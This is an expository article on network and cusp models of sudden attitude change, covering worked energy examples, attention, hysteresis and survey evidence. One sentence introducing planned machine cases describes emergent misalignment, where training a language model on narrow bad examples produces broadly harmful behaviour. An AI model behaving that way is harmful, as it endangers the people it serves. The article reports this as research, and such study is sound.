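# Network Models of Sudden Change in Beliefs and Values, Compared with Abrupt Generalization in Neural Networks

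## Beliefs as a network that settles into stable states

Network models of belief change are formal models that treat a person's beliefs, feelings, values and habits as linked elements. Some pairs support each other, others conflict, and the whole set drifts towards a pattern in which the linked elements agree. Psychologists use these models to explain why an opinion can withstand a great deal of contrary evidence with no visible change and then reverse suddenly. The mathematics comes largely from the physics of magnets. Closely related mathematics describes some artificial neural networks, which are computer programs built from many simple connected units, and certain neural networks also change abruptly while they learn. How much the human and machine changes have in common, beyond looking alike on a graph, is an open question.

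### Elements, links and energy

Each element of the network is one belief, feeling, value or behaviour. In the simplest models, its state is +1 if the person holds it and −1 if not. *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics* (Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman, 2022) gives the example of an attitude towards an acquaintance. Its elements include judging the person kind, judging the person honest, feeling affection and spending time together, and the overall attitude is the sum of their states.

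A link measures how strongly two elements support or oppose each other. A positive link favours equal states, a negative link favours opposite states, and a link of zero means neither element affects the other. Dalege and colleagues interpret links as inferences. For example, someone who sees a person act caringly may conclude that the person is also honest. Outside information is the push that evidence or experience exerts on an element. Dalege and colleagues include standing dispositions in this, so a trusting person starts with a push towards judging any newcomer honest.

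Energy, a term borrowed from physics, is a number that measures how badly a pattern of states fits the links and the outside information. It is low when linked elements agree and high when they conflict. Van der Maas (2024), in *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, pictures a ball rolling through a landscape whose height is the energy. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley and rolls back there after a small knock. Such a resting pattern is called an attractor. A landscape with two valleys has two attractors under the same outside conditions, which is called bistability. In that case, knowing the whole landscape is not enough to tell which valley the ball is in.

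### Three beliefs and one push

For example, a network could contain three beliefs about a new colleague: that she is honest, that she is kind and that she is reliable. A link of strength 1 connects each pair. The person initially believes none of the three, so they all start at −1. Good experiences with the colleague push every belief towards +1 with the same strength, h.

The beliefs update one at a time. A belief's update depends on the sum of h and the states of the other two. The belief becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

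At the start, the other two beliefs contribute −2, so the total for any belief is h − 2. With h at 0.5 the total is −1.5, and with h at 1.9 it is −0.1. The total is negative in both cases, so no belief changes. An interviewer would find no change even though the person has had a run of good experiences.

At h = 2.1 the total becomes +0.1, just enough to flip the first belief, say honesty. Kindness now has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1. These cancel, so its total is 2.1, more than enough to flip it too. Both of reliability's neighbours are then at +1, so its total is 4.1 and it also flips.

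If the experiences then turn bad, h falls. With all three beliefs at +1, the total for each is h + 2. When h reaches 0, the total is still 2, and the person keeps the good opinion although the outside information no longer favours it. At h = −1.9 the total is 0.1 and the opinion still holds. Once h falls below −2, one belief flips back and the other two follow. Between −2 and +2 both patterns are stable, and which one the person holds depends on the past, an effect called hysteresis. Dalege and colleagues describe how, in everyday life, it takes a disproportionate number of bad meetings to change someone's mind after a few good first ones.

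The energy shows why. Writing a, b and c for the three states, it is

E = −(ab + ac + bc) − h(a + b + c).

When h = 0 and all three beliefs agree, each of the three pairs contributes −1, so the energy is −3. If one belief differs, one pair agrees and two conflict, so the energy is +1.

| Beliefs at +1 | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| one | +1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
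| two | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| all three | −3 | −6 | −9 | −12 |

In the column for h = 1, the pattern with all three beliefs at +1 has by far the lowest energy, yet a network with none at +1 does not change, because the first flip would raise the energy from 0 to 2. Van der Maas calls such a state metastable, meaning that it holds for now although a state with lower energy exists. The first flip raises the energy by 4 − 2h, so this barrier shrinks as the evidence grows and disappears at h = 2.

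Without links, each belief would flip independently as soon as h passed zero. Links of strength w raise the threshold to 2w, and once one belief crosses it, the rest flip too. The push can be unequal. A push of 2.1 on honesty and 0.1 on each of the others, 2.3 in total, flips all three beliefs, while the same total split equally, about 0.77 each, flips none. In this model, strong evidence of honesty can therefore change beliefs that moderate evidence on every point would leave unchanged.

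The strict rule is an idealization. In the models that psychologists use, an element sometimes moves against its total, but this happens less often when attention is higher, meaning that the person thinks or cares more about the matter. When Dalege and colleagues simulated a ten-element network at three levels of attention, hysteresis appeared only where attention was high enough. They conclude that people shift unimportant attitudes in step with the information they get. Van der Maas adds, following the physicist Robert Gilmore, that a lot of noise makes jumps come earlier and can hide hysteresis, so a failure to find it in rough data is weak evidence that only one stable state exists.

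### Balance, dissonance and memory

The idea that attitudes tend toward consistency predates the mathematical models of it. The encyclopedia article *Cognitive Consistency Theories* names the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory as the earliest cognitive consistency theory. *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization* (Heider, 1946) considers a person, another person and a thing. The first person likes or dislikes each of the other two, and the other person either belongs with the thing (for example, by having made it or owning it) or does not. The triad is in balance if all three relations are positive, or if two are negative and one is positive. For example, it is in balance when someone likes a friend for getting rid of an object they both found ugly. If the triad is out of balance, forces arise that change either the attitudes or the relation between the other person and the thing. If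 no change is possible, the first person feels tension.

Heider's scheme translates directly into a network. The two attitudes are elements, the relation between friend and thing is a link, and his balanced triads are exactly the combinations with low energy. He hesitated over three negative relations, which he thought too indeterminate to make a good balance, but under the energy rule they are a conflict. Cartwright and Harary generalized the scheme in *Structural Balance* (1956). Heider's relations have signs but no strengths, so they can't be used to calculate a threshold like the h = 2 above.

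In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), two cognitions are dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other, as when a smoker knows that smoking is harmful. Festinger held that dissonance is unpleasant, that it grows with the importance of the cognitions and the share of them that conflict, and that people act to reduce it. The smoker can quit or look for reasons to doubt the medical research.

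*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), a paper from a different field, modeled memory as a network of units that are either on or off. At random moments, each unit adds up its inputs and switches on or off depending on the total. Hopfield showed that if every link has the same strength in both directions, no switch raises the network's energy, so the network must settle into a stable state at a local energy minimum. These stable states serve as memories. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, a network that started with up to five units wrong ended at the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time.

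Two of Hopfield's side results matter for beliefs. About 10% of random starts ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning, so a network can have attractors that nobody put there. Hopfield also tested networks whose connections could be stronger in one direction than the other, which is relevant because one belief may well support another more than the other supports it. These networks still usually settled into a stable state, but some alternated between two states or moved among a few similar ones.

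### Settling and learning

Hopfield's network recalls a memory by settling, in which the units' states change while the links between them stay fixed. It stores a memory by learning, which changes the links. His storage rule adds 1 to the link between two units if they share a state in the pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. Storing the pattern "honest, kind, reliable" once makes every link 1, as in the worked example. The same links also make the opposite pattern stable.

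Learning can change the links between beliefs without immediately changing the beliefs themselves, and this affects how they respond later. Suppose the good experiences hold steady at h = 1.5 while the person remains unconvinced. With links of strength 1, the threshold is 2, so the beliefs stay as they are. If the links slowly weaken, the threshold falls, and once their strength drops below 0.75 all three beliefs flip, although no new evidence has arrived. Strengthening the links raises the threshold, so at strength 1.5 the person changes only when h passes 3. An observer who sees only the flip cannot tell whether h rose or the links changed.

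Van der Maas simulated learning of this kind in an attitude network of ten elements that started with random links. The rule strengthened the link between two elements that shared a state, pushed it towards a negative value when they differed, and let every link decay a little. After 500 updates the links had become consistent with one another. He takes this to explain how a person can come to hold a stable attitude without thinking about it much, since strong links keep the attitude stable as attention did before. The simulation shows what the rule can produce, but not whether people's links change this way.

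This distinction matters for the comparison with neural networks because training adjusts a network's links. An abrupt change during training therefore comes from learning, whereas most of the models of human attitudes describe a network settling into a stable state.

### Real jumps and fast changes

A steep curve does not prove that two stable states exist. A second person might have three unlinked beliefs that each need a good deal of evidence to flip. Honesty flips when h passes 1.9, kindness at 2.0 and reliability at 2.1. If h rises quickly from 1.8 to 2.2, this person's opinion reverses as abruptly as the first person's.

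Van der Maas describes a test that distinguishes the two cases by holding the push, h, constant partway through the change. If h is held at 1.95 for the person without links, one belief stays flipped and the other two don't flip, however long h stays there. The intermediate state is stable, and the change was merely fast. If h is held at 2.1 for the person with links just after the first belief flips, the other two still flip. They would do so even if h fell back to 0.1 at that moment. Reversing the push also distinguishes the two people, because only the unlinked beliefs flip back at the same values of h at which they flipped forward.

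Few researchers can hold the pressure on a person's beliefs constant, and van der Maas warns that a time series alone often cannot distinguish a jump from a merely fast change. He recommends looking for several signs together. One is bimodality, where people's answers cluster at two values with few in between. A fast change can also produce bimodality, because most measurements then fall before or after the change, but its absence should count against a jump. Van der Maas says he often looked for two clusters in measures of arithmetic learning, never found convincing evidence of them, and rethought his hypothesis.

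Better evidence comes from showing that the middle is unstable, or that the switch happens at different points in the two directions. Van der Maas and colleagues tested for an unstable middle with a game in which players made quick choices and earned the most for getting 75% right. Players alternated between fast guessing and slower, accurate responses instead of settling at a moderate pace that would give 75%. To test for different switching points, his group used flashing lights at the corners of a rectangle, which viewers see as moving either up and down or side to side. As the experimenters gradually stretched the rectangle, the perceived motion switched late, at a shape that depended on which way they were stretching it. Viewers reported only after each trial, so slow reporting could not account for the lag.

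Both experiments concern choices and perceptions that last seconds and that the experimenter can closely control. Van der Maas concedes that the evidence for sudden conversions in attitudes is largely anecdotal, and that catching one in repeated measurements is very hard. Each claimed case therefore needs to be checked individually.

Seven cases concern people: ten linked judgments of one person; political attitudes and how much people care about them; opinions on vaccines and genetically modified food; chemists' move from phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, to oxygen; experiments on forbidden toys, free choices and the ranking of values; opinions on a court case and on the Gulf War that shifted together; and sudden mathematical insights and reported life changes. The other two concern machines. In one, a small neural network learning modular addition (sums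 that wrap around, like hours on a clock) gets unseen examples right long after it has fitted its training examples, a delay known as grokking. In the other, training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The same questions apply to every case: what changes suddenly, what drives the change, and is there evidence of two stable states?

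## Ten linked judgments of one person: the attitude network

The simplest case is one person's opinion of another, and psychologists have worked out its mathematics in the most detail. The theory comes mainly from a group at the University of Amsterdam. Its Causal Attitude Network model describes the elements and links that make up an attitude, and its Attitudinal Entropy framework describes how attention affects them.

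### An attitude without a hidden cause

People who call a politician honest also tend to call him caring and to feel hopeful about him. The traditional explanation is that a hidden attitude causes all of these answers, much as the temperature of a room causes the readings of two thermometers. *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) objects that thermometers do not affect each other, whereas beliefs and feelings do. For example, the belief that snakes are dangerous makes people afraid of them. In the Causal Attitude Network model, the answers go together because beliefs and feelings affect one another, and the attitude is the network they form. *Theoretical Note* (2025) places the model in an older family of "constraint satisfaction" models and argues that its new contribution is using network science and statistical physics to predict how an attitude's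 structure affects the way it changes.

The 2016 paper describes an imaginary voter, Bob, as he forms an opinion of Barack Obama during the 2008 campaign. Bob first judges that Obama is honest, then that he is moral and caring. Judgments that Obama is intelligent, competent and a good leader form a second cluster, which connects to the first because Bob thinks a good leader must care about people like him. Bob then feels hope, pride and sympathy toward Obama, puts a sticker on his car and votes for him. New judgments, feelings and actions attach most readily to similar ones and to those that already have many links.

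Dalege and colleagues see clusters as a compromise between consistency, which favours aligning every element, and accuracy, which may require thinking someone kind but incompetent. If the links between two clusters are weak, a mixed view adds little energy, and one cluster can flip suddenly while the other stays the same.

To look for such clusters in real data, they estimated networks from a 1984 survey of 2,257 Americans. The network for Ronald Reagan was only slightly more clustered than chance would produce. Its index of "small-world" structure (tight clusters joined by a few shortcuts) was 1.16, against an upper limit of 1.13 for random networks. Negative feelings formed a separate cluster, and the belief that Reagan set a good example was the most important bridge between parts of the network. The researchers infer that a change in those feelings would spread to the rest only if that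 belief changed too. The whole pattern is therefore most likely to flip at once, as in the example of the three beliefs about a colleague, when strong links run through the entire network.

### Energy, probability and flips

The energy formula for three beliefs extends to any number of elements:

E(x) = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ hᵢxᵢ

Here x is a whole pattern of states, xᵢ is the state of element i, wᵢⱼ is the link between elements i and j, and hᵢ is the push on element i. The first sum runs over all linked pairs. According to Dalege and colleagues, the dispositions included in the push differ because people feel joy more often than contempt, some people like most things they meet, and a belief is easier to hold again if the person has held it before.

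The probability of finding the person in pattern x is

P(x) = e^(−βE(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−βE) over all possible patterns, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ten elements have 1,024 possible patterns. The symbol β stands for attention. At β = 0 every pattern is equally likely, however inconsistent, and as β grows the patterns with the lowest energy take nearly all the probability. The 2016 model has no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1.

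A third formula governs how the pattern changes from moment to moment. A simulation picks one element at random and calculates ΔE, the amount by which flipping it would raise the energy. The element then flips with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βΔE))

In the new-colleague example, flipping the first belief raises the energy by 2 when outside information is 1. The belief flips in 45% of updates at β = 0.1, in 12% at β = 1 and in about 0.25% at β = 3. The example's strict rule, under which the belief never flips, is the limit of very high attention (β).

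Bob's opinion shows what the formulas mean for persuasion. Suppose he judges Obama competent, intelligent and a good leader, with links of 0.5 and a push of 0.3 on each element. An argument then lowers the push on competence to −0.3. Dalege and colleagues calculated the probabilities after the argument, and the same formula gives those before it:

| Bob's judgments | Before the argument | After it |
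|---|---|---|
| all three held | 66% | 44% |
| all three dropped | 11% | 24% |
| only competence dropped | 5% | 11% |
| any other pattern | 18% | 20% |

Holding all three judgments is still the most likely single pattern, although the argument was strong enough to reverse the push on competence. Bob is more than twice as likely to drop all three as to drop competence alone. This leads to the paper's testable prediction that if one element changes and stays changed, others should change too.

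They then varied the strength of the links. After the argument, the chance that Bob no longer thinks Obama competent is 62% with weak links of 0.1 and 38% with strong links of 1. Strong links therefore protect the judgment under attack, but they make Bob more likely to drop the other two judgments if he does drop that one. Given that he has dropped competence, the chance that he has dropped the other two as well is 89% with strong links and 18% with weak ones.

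### What attention does

Strong links and high attention have similar effects, because β multiplies the whole energy. The later paper, *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* (2018), gives attention a central role. It starts from the observation that weak attitudes are both inconsistent and unstable, and treats both properties as signs of entropy, a measure of randomness. It proposes that the network lowers its entropy through many local reductions in energy, and that paying attention to the subject of the attitude strengthens this process.

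When the three beliefs about the colleague have links of 1 and no outside information, they all agree 33% of the time at β = 0.1, not much more than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. The entropy is 2.98 bits, out of a maximum of 3. At β = 1 they all agree 95% of the time and the entropy is 1.4 bits, mostly from uncertainty about whether the shared verdict is favourable or unfavourable.

The framework explains the "mere thought" effect, in which thinking about something makes a person's opinion of it more extreme. Attention strengthens the inferences between elements, so the elements align. In simulations of 10,000 ten-element networks, Dalege and colleagues found that the overall attitude, which runs from −10 to +10, clustered around 0 at low attention and at the two extremes at higher attention.

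### Sweeping the information up and down

In the simulation that showed hysteresis only at high enough attention, Dalege and colleagues applied the same push to all ten elements and changed it gradually. One set of runs moved from a strongly negative push, as if the person had mostly had bad experiences of someone, to a positive one, and the other set ran in the opposite direction. They repeated both at three levels of attention, with β at 1/1000, 1/75 and 1/25. These values can be interpreted only relative to the sizes of the links and the push, because β affects the model only through its product with the energy.

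When an important attitude does give way in the model, the change is extreme. The paper's example is an ardent supporter of a politician, who discounts bad news for as long as possible and then becomes a fierce opponent without passing through indifference. The simulation shows that the model behaves this way, but not that real supporters do.

### The averaged attitude

Simulations show when a jump happens for particular settings, but an averaged version of the model makes the threshold easy to calculate. It replaces the states of an element's neighbours with m, the average state of the whole network, which runs from −1 (every element unfavourable) to +1 (every element favourable). J is the total strength of the links to one element. The total pull on that element is then Jm + h, and its probability of being at +1 rises with the pull along an S-shaped curve. Subtracting the probability of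 −1 from that of +1 gives its expected state, tanh(β(Jm + h)), where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1. Since the element is typical of the network, its expected state must equal the average:

m = tanh(β(Jm + h))

Any value of m that satisfies the equation is a possible resting point, although some are unstable. With h = 0, a neutral attitude (m = 0) always satisfies it. Near neutral, a small lean of m produces a lean of βJm. If βJ is less than 1, the lean shrinks and the attitude returns to neutral. If βJ is greater than 1, the lean grows until the curve flattens out, and the network settles into one of two stable attitudes, favourable or unfavourable.

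The table shows the resting attitude as outside information rises, for J = 2 and two levels of attention, β. At β = 0.4 (βJ = 0.8) there is one resting point, while at β = 1 (βJ = 2) the resting attitude depends on the starting point.

| Outside information h | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4, any start | 0 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 | +0.63 |
| β = 1, starting unfavourable | −0.96 | −0.93 | −0.87 | −0.80 | +0.99 |
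| β = 1, starting favourable | +0.96 | +0.97 | +0.98 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

At the higher attention, the unfavourable attitude weakens slowly as the evidence improves, reaching −0.71 when h is about 0.53. At that point the unfavourable resting point disappears and the attitude jumps to +0.99. To reverse the jump, h must fall to about −0.53. Doubling attention to β = 2 raises the threshold to about 1.07, and at very high attention it approaches 2, the value found with the strict rule for three beliefs. A graph of the resting points against attention and information has the shape of the cusp model, which the next section applies to political attitudes.

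A change in attention can also flip an attitude while the evidence stays the same. Suppose h stays at 0.3, well short of the threshold, and the attitude sits at −0.91. If attention drops to β = 0.4, the unfavourable resting point disappears and the attitude drifts to +0.44. When attention returns to β = 1, the attitude rises to +0.98 and stays there. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a conference abstract, concludes that to change the opinion of someone who is highly involved, a persuader has to provide information without increasing attention.

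Versions of the averaged equation differ in the role they give attention (β). Finnemann, Borsboom and colleagues (2021), in *The Theoretical and Statistical Ising Model*, write it as m = tanh(βJm + h), so attention strengthens the links but not the push from evidence. In the energy formula above, β multiplies both. The choice is a psychological assumption about whether people who think harder about a matter also give more weight to the evidence.

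### Why ten elements jump less cleanly

The averaged equation leaves out chance fluctuations. These cancel out in a very large network, but in a small one a few elements can flip by chance and cause the rest to flip. Finnemann and colleagues note that the approximation works better for larger and denser networks. In their simulation of 40 elements, the point where the attitude splits into two branches was already blurred.

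For ten elements the effect is large. When every element is linked to every other, with β = 1, J = 2 and no outside information, the averaged equation predicts that an unfavourable attitude lasts forever. In the actual network, starting with all ten elements at −1, the majority turns favourable after about 3,600 single-element updates on average, or 360 per element. At h = 0.3 it takes about 430 updates, or 43 per element, even though the threshold in the averaged equation is 0.53. With twenty elements and no outside information, the wait rises to about 8,300 updates per element. The two attitudes in a small network are therefore long-lived but not permanent. The ten-element network that Dalege and colleagues followed for 1,000 steps at high attention moved back and forth between the two extremes.

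The gap between the upward and downward paths, called hysteresis, is wider when the information changes quickly, because a ten-element network then has less time to flip by chance before the threshold. People with identical networks would also flip at different moments, so the average of their answers could rise smoothly even though each person jumped.

### Strong attitudes and dense networks

If strong links make an attitude resist change, the networks of people with strong attitudes should have stronger links. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, using surveys of 18,795 participants across the nine American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Before each election, participants said which qualities they saw in each of the two main candidates and which feelings he had aroused. The researchers reduced every answer to yes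 or no and divided the participants into three groups by their interest in the campaign. This gave one network for each group, candidate and election, or 54 in total.

To estimate a network, they predicted each answer from all the others and used a statistical penalty to remove weak connections. They measured density by the average length of the shortest path between two elements, counting a strong link as a short distance. The average was 2.44 in the groups with low interest, 2.07 with intermediate interest and 1.80 with high interest. All three differences were statistically significant, and the gap between high and low interest was 2.8 standard deviations.

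The researchers also asked participants to rate each candidate from 0 to 100 before and after the election and to report their vote. In groups with denser networks, which have shorter paths between elements, the first rating predicted the vote better and ratings were more stable. Path length had a correlation of −0.71 with predictive power and −0.66 with stability, both adjusted for the number of elements in the network.

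These correlations are strong, but they do not show that the links cause the stability. They do not control for interest itself, and interested voters might have stable opinions for other reasons, such as party loyalty. The networks also describe groups, not individuals, a problem that the section on vaccine opinions discusses.

The estimates cannot separate links from attention either. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) treats β as the pressure towards consistency and shows that raising it produces a denser network in the data, even if the underlying links stay the same. Finnemann and colleagues point out that a single fitted network usually gives no separate estimate of β. The denser networks of interested voters could therefore reflect stronger links, more attention or both.

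More fundamentally, a hidden cause can produce the same pattern of answers as linked judgments would. Dalege and colleagues demonstrated this with intelligence tests, on which people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. They generated this pattern first by linking the skills, then without links by giving some simulated people a higher disposition for every skill. For this reason, Finnemann and colleagues argue that fitting a network to survey answers is weak evidence for the theory. They recommend observing a system over time to see whether it shows the predicted split and hysteresis. They knew of no study that had measured the critical point at which a psychological system goes from disorder to order.

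The election study predicts that strong attitudes change in an all-or-none way and weak ones gradually, but it tested only stability and the link to voting, and it observed no jumps. Reducing graded answers to yes or no would also hide any intermediate positions. *Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* (2025) extends the averaged theory to elements with more than two values, partly to represent neutral opinions.

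### How the links become consistent

All the examples so far assume that the links are compatible. In the Amsterdam theory, links grow stronger the more a person thinks about or deals with the matter, but stronger links can still be incompatible. Suppose belief A supports both B and C, while B and C conflict, all with strength 1. With no outside information, six of the eight patterns tie for the lowest energy, −1. However high attention rises, the person keeps moving among these six, and the entropy never falls below about 2.6 bits. If all three links are positive, only two patterns tie, and high attention brings the entropy down to about 1 bit.

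The second network is balanced in Heider's sense because the product of its three links is positive. Attention reduces entropy well only in balanced networks, but the Attitudinal Entropy framework did not explain why people's networks should be balanced. *The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* (2025) addresses this gap by adding Hebbian learning, in which links change to fit the states of the elements they connect, as in Hopfield's storage rule and van der Maas's simulation. The paper shows that high attention and Hebbian learning together move a network towards balance.

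The example with the conflicting link shows why attention matters. Suppose the person holds all three beliefs for a while, and learning weakens the conflict between B and C from −1 to −0.8, with the other links unchanged. The pattern with all three beliefs now has an energy of −1.2, while the patterns that drop B or C each have −0.8. At β = 1, the full pattern is only 1.5 times as likely as either of the others, so the person soon leaves it and learning pushes the links in other directions. At β = 5, it is 7.4 times as likely, so the person stays in it longer and learning weakens the conflict further, until the link between B and C eventually becomes positive.

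In the model, attention also depends on how unstable the attitude is, and the dispositions of individual elements can change through learning. The model therefore combines settling and learning, which the earlier theory treated separately.

### An objection from memory research

Researchers who model human memory have criticized the theory for having little connection to what they know about how people remember. *A Comparison of Two Memory Models of Attitude Retrieval* (Orr, Lebiere and colleagues, 2024) compared the attitude network with ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking whose memory component makes frequently and recently used memories easier to recall. The comparison used ten judgments and feelings about Obama from 5,728 people in the 2012 election survey. In the most common pattern, 23% of people reported anger and fear and none of the eight positive reactions. In the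 next most common, 13% reported all eight positive reactions and neither anger nor fear.

Both models reproduced these two patterns, but the network got their proportions wrong. In 100 recalls at moderate noise, it produced the favourable pattern 59 times and the hostile one 33 times. ACT-R produced them 31 and 56 times, close to the ratio in the survey. The researchers then prompted each model with one reaction at a time. Given anger or fear, ACT-R mostly recalled the hostile pattern, while the network gave a mixture of the two. The researchers conclude that the network needs a sensible way of responding to such prompts, and they object that its learning and recall are separate procedures.

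The comparison favours ACT-R in some ways. ACT-R stored all 487 distinct response patterns, each as often as it occurred, so matching their frequencies was close to automatic. The network had to summarize the same data in 55 numbers: ten dispositions and 45 links. A prompt of anger also ruled out any ACT-R memory without anger, whereas it only pushed the network towards anger, and the other elements could override that push. The Causal Attitude Network model already allows a closer equivalent, fixing the element in one state, as Dalege and colleagues do when Bob learns something that makes it impossible for him to think Obama competent.

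The Learning Ising Attitude Model partly answers the complaint about learning, since its links change while the attitude is settling. But the network model and ACT-R still differ in a way that matters for sudden change. As Orr and colleagues raised the noise, which corresponds to lowering attention, the network kept producing a handful of patterns until the noise reached 1, and then the number of patterns rose steeply, whereas in ACT-R it rose gradually. An experiment that reduced attention step by step could help decide between the models by showing whether people's answers lose consistency suddenly or gradually.

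## Political attitudes and involvement: the cusp model

Psychologists proposed that attitudes change gradually when people care little and jump when they care a lot. They made this proposal before anyone had derived the pattern from models of linked beliefs, taking it instead from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a smooth change in a system's conditions can produce an abrupt change in its state. René Thom developed the theory and Christopher Zeeman popularized it in the 1970s. Thom proved that, when only a few conditions vary, there are seven basic types of abrupt change. The cusp is the simplest type in which a system jumps from one stable state to another.

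### Information and involvement

The cusp model of attitudes has one equation:

V(X) = −aX − ½bX² + ¼X⁴

X is the attitude, which is negative if the person is against something, positive if in favour and zero if neutral. V acts like energy in the attitude network, so the attitude moves towards the bottom of a valley. The "normal" variable, a, stands for information and pushes the attitude in one direction. The "splitting" variable, b, stands for involvement, or how much the person cares about the matter, and determines whether V can have two valleys instead of one.

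Van der Maas gives the attitude to abortion as one example. In this example, information covers everything that inclines a person to one side, including political and religious orientation and personal experience. He uses involvement and attention interchangeably, but notes that attention can change within minutes while involvement changes over weeks or months.

The attitude changes at a rate given by the downhill slope of V:

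dX/dt = a + bX − X³

The term bX feeds the attitude back into itself, so an existing lean tends to grow if b is positive and shrink if b is negative. The last term keeps the lean from growing without limit. The attitude stops changing where the three terms add up to zero, as the table shows for an uninvolved person (b = −1) and an involved one (b = 3).

| Information a | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
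| b = −1, any start | −1 | −0.68 | 0 | +0.68 | +1 |
| b = 3, starting against | −2 | −1.88 | −1.73 | −1.53 | −1, then jumps to +2 |
| b = 3, starting in favour | +1, then jumps to −2 | +1.53 | +1.73 | +1.88 | +2 |

An uninvolved person's attitude follows the information. An involved person who starts against remains firmly against when the information, a, is balanced, and their attitude is still −1.18 when a reaches 1.9. At a = 2 the valley disappears and the attitude jumps from −1 to 2. It drops back, from 1 to −2, only when a falls to −2.

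The jump points follow from the shape of V. A valley disappears when it merges with the hilltop beside it, and at that point both the slope and the curvature of V are zero. Zero slope means a = X³ − bX, and zero curvature means 3X² = b. Combining the two gives

27a² = 4b³

With b = 3, both sides of the equation equal 108 when a is 2 or −2. When b is zero or negative, the attitude never jumps. The information needed for a jump rises faster than involvement. For example, doubling b from 3 to 6 raises the threshold from 2 to 5.66. For b = 2, the formula gives a threshold of 1.09, but van der Maas's illustration of that case shows the jump at about 1.5.

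Van der Maas demonstrates the model with a business card. A card squeezed from its ends stays bent to one side after a sideways push, but a card that isn't squeezed springs back to the middle. Similarly, an uninvolved person returns to neutral once the persuasion stops.

Involvement can also divide people who have the same balanced information. As involvement (b) rises while information (a) stays at zero, the single valley at neutral splits in two. Neutral people who begin to care about an issue, perhaps because they discuss it, may therefore separate into opposing camps. An involved person with balanced information may also swing between the extremes. Van der Maas interprets this as ambivalence, in contrast to the indifference of uninvolved people.

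### From the attitude network to the cusp

Van der Maas calls a cusp that researchers simply assume a "phenomenological" model, and finds it less convincing than one derived from a mechanism. The attitude network provides a derivation. Its averaged equation, m = tanh(β(Jm + h)), has the equivalent form

artanh(m) = βJm + βh

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For small m, artanh(m) is approximately m + m³/3. Substituting this and multiplying by 3 gives

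m³ − 3(βJ − 1)m − 3βh = 0

The resting points of the cusp satisfy X³ − bX − a = 0, which has the same form, with

b = 3(βJ − 1) and a = 3βh

The attitude X is now the average state of the person's beliefs, feelings and behaviours. The splitting variable b is positive exactly when βJ is greater than 1, which is also the condition for two stable attitudes in the averaged network.

In the derived cusp, unlike an assumed one, b depends on the strength of the links as well as on attention, so someone with densely linked beliefs could jump at a moderate level of attention. The two inputs are also not fully separate, because β appears in both. In the version of the averaged equation where attention does not multiply the evidence, a is 3h and attention affects only b.

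The approximation is accurate only near the point where the two attitudes first separate. With β = 1 and J = 1.1, it predicts a jump at h = 0.0211, close to the averaged equation's 0.0205. With J = 2, which gives b = 3, it predicts a jump at 0.67, while the averaged equation gives 0.53. It also gives resting attitudes of ±1.73 at h = 0, which is impossible for an average of states between −1 and +1. The cusp preserves the pattern of jumps and hysteresis, but not the exact values. Van der Maas and colleagues found in simulations that networks with missing links and unequal weights, some of them negative, still followed a cusp well.

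### The catastrophe flags

Gilmore listed observable signs of a cusp, called catastrophe flags. The table shows what evidence of these flags can come from a survey that questions each person once.

| Flag | Prediction | Can a single survey test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A small change in information produces a large change in attitude | No, researchers need frequent measurements of the same person |
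| Two peaks | Involved people's answers cluster at two values | Yes |
| Empty middle | Involved people cannot keep an intermediate attitude | Partly, because few people in the middle does not prove that the middle is unstable |
| Divergence | One cluster splits into two as involvement rises | Yes, by comparing people with different levels of involvement |
| Hysteresis | The attitude switches at different points as information rises and falls | No, the information has to change in both directions |
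| Warning signs near a jump | The attitude fluctuates more, reacts more strongly and recovers more slowly | No, researchers need repeated measurements |

The last row combines three flags, which researchers also call early-warning signals.

The two flags that suit surveys best, two peaks in the distribution of attitudes and divergence, can be detected without seeing anyone change their mind. But two peaks can also appear when each person's attitude responds smoothly, if the information people receive has two peaks, for example because most follow one of two parties. Divergence is harder to explain this way, because the information would have to be more divided among people who care more. That is possible, since involved people may also read more partisan sources.

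Researchers can also fit the cusp directly to survey answers, with a method that Loren Cobb and colleagues developed. The method adds random noise to the equation, so the valleys become peaks of a probability curve. If the probability is proportional to e^(−V), then at b = 3 with balanced information each peak is 9.5 times as high as the curve at neutral. It estimates how strongly each survey question affects a and b, and researchers compare the result with a simpler straight-line model. When van der Maas tested this comparison on simulated data, it favoured the simpler model at low b, where the cusp is almost a straight line.

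The method treats all data points as independent, so it cannot be used on repeated measurements of one person. Its result may also depend on how the survey words its answer options, because stretching or compressing the attitude scale can change the number of peaks in the distribution of attitudes. Two alternative methods have a more serious flaw. They do not distinguish stable states from unstable ones, so people in the supposedly empty middle of the scale improve the model's fit when they should worsen it.

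### What the surveys found

Latané and Nowak (1994) presented the first evidence for the cusp in attitudes, using data on demobilization, the release of troops from service, that Stouffer and colleagues had published in 1949. Respondents rated how favourable they were on a scale from 0 to 6 and how strongly they felt about their answer from 0 to 5. According to van der Maas, the answers of people with weak feelings formed one bell-shaped cluster, while those of people with stronger feelings formed two. He also fitted a cusp in which strength of feeling could affect both inputs, and found that it affected only the splitting variable, as the model predicts.

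This is a clear case of divergence, but the question about strength of feeling weakens the evidence. Respondents rated how strongly they felt about the answer they had given, and someone who chooses an extreme answer may report strong feelings for that reason alone. That could produce part of the pattern without any jump.

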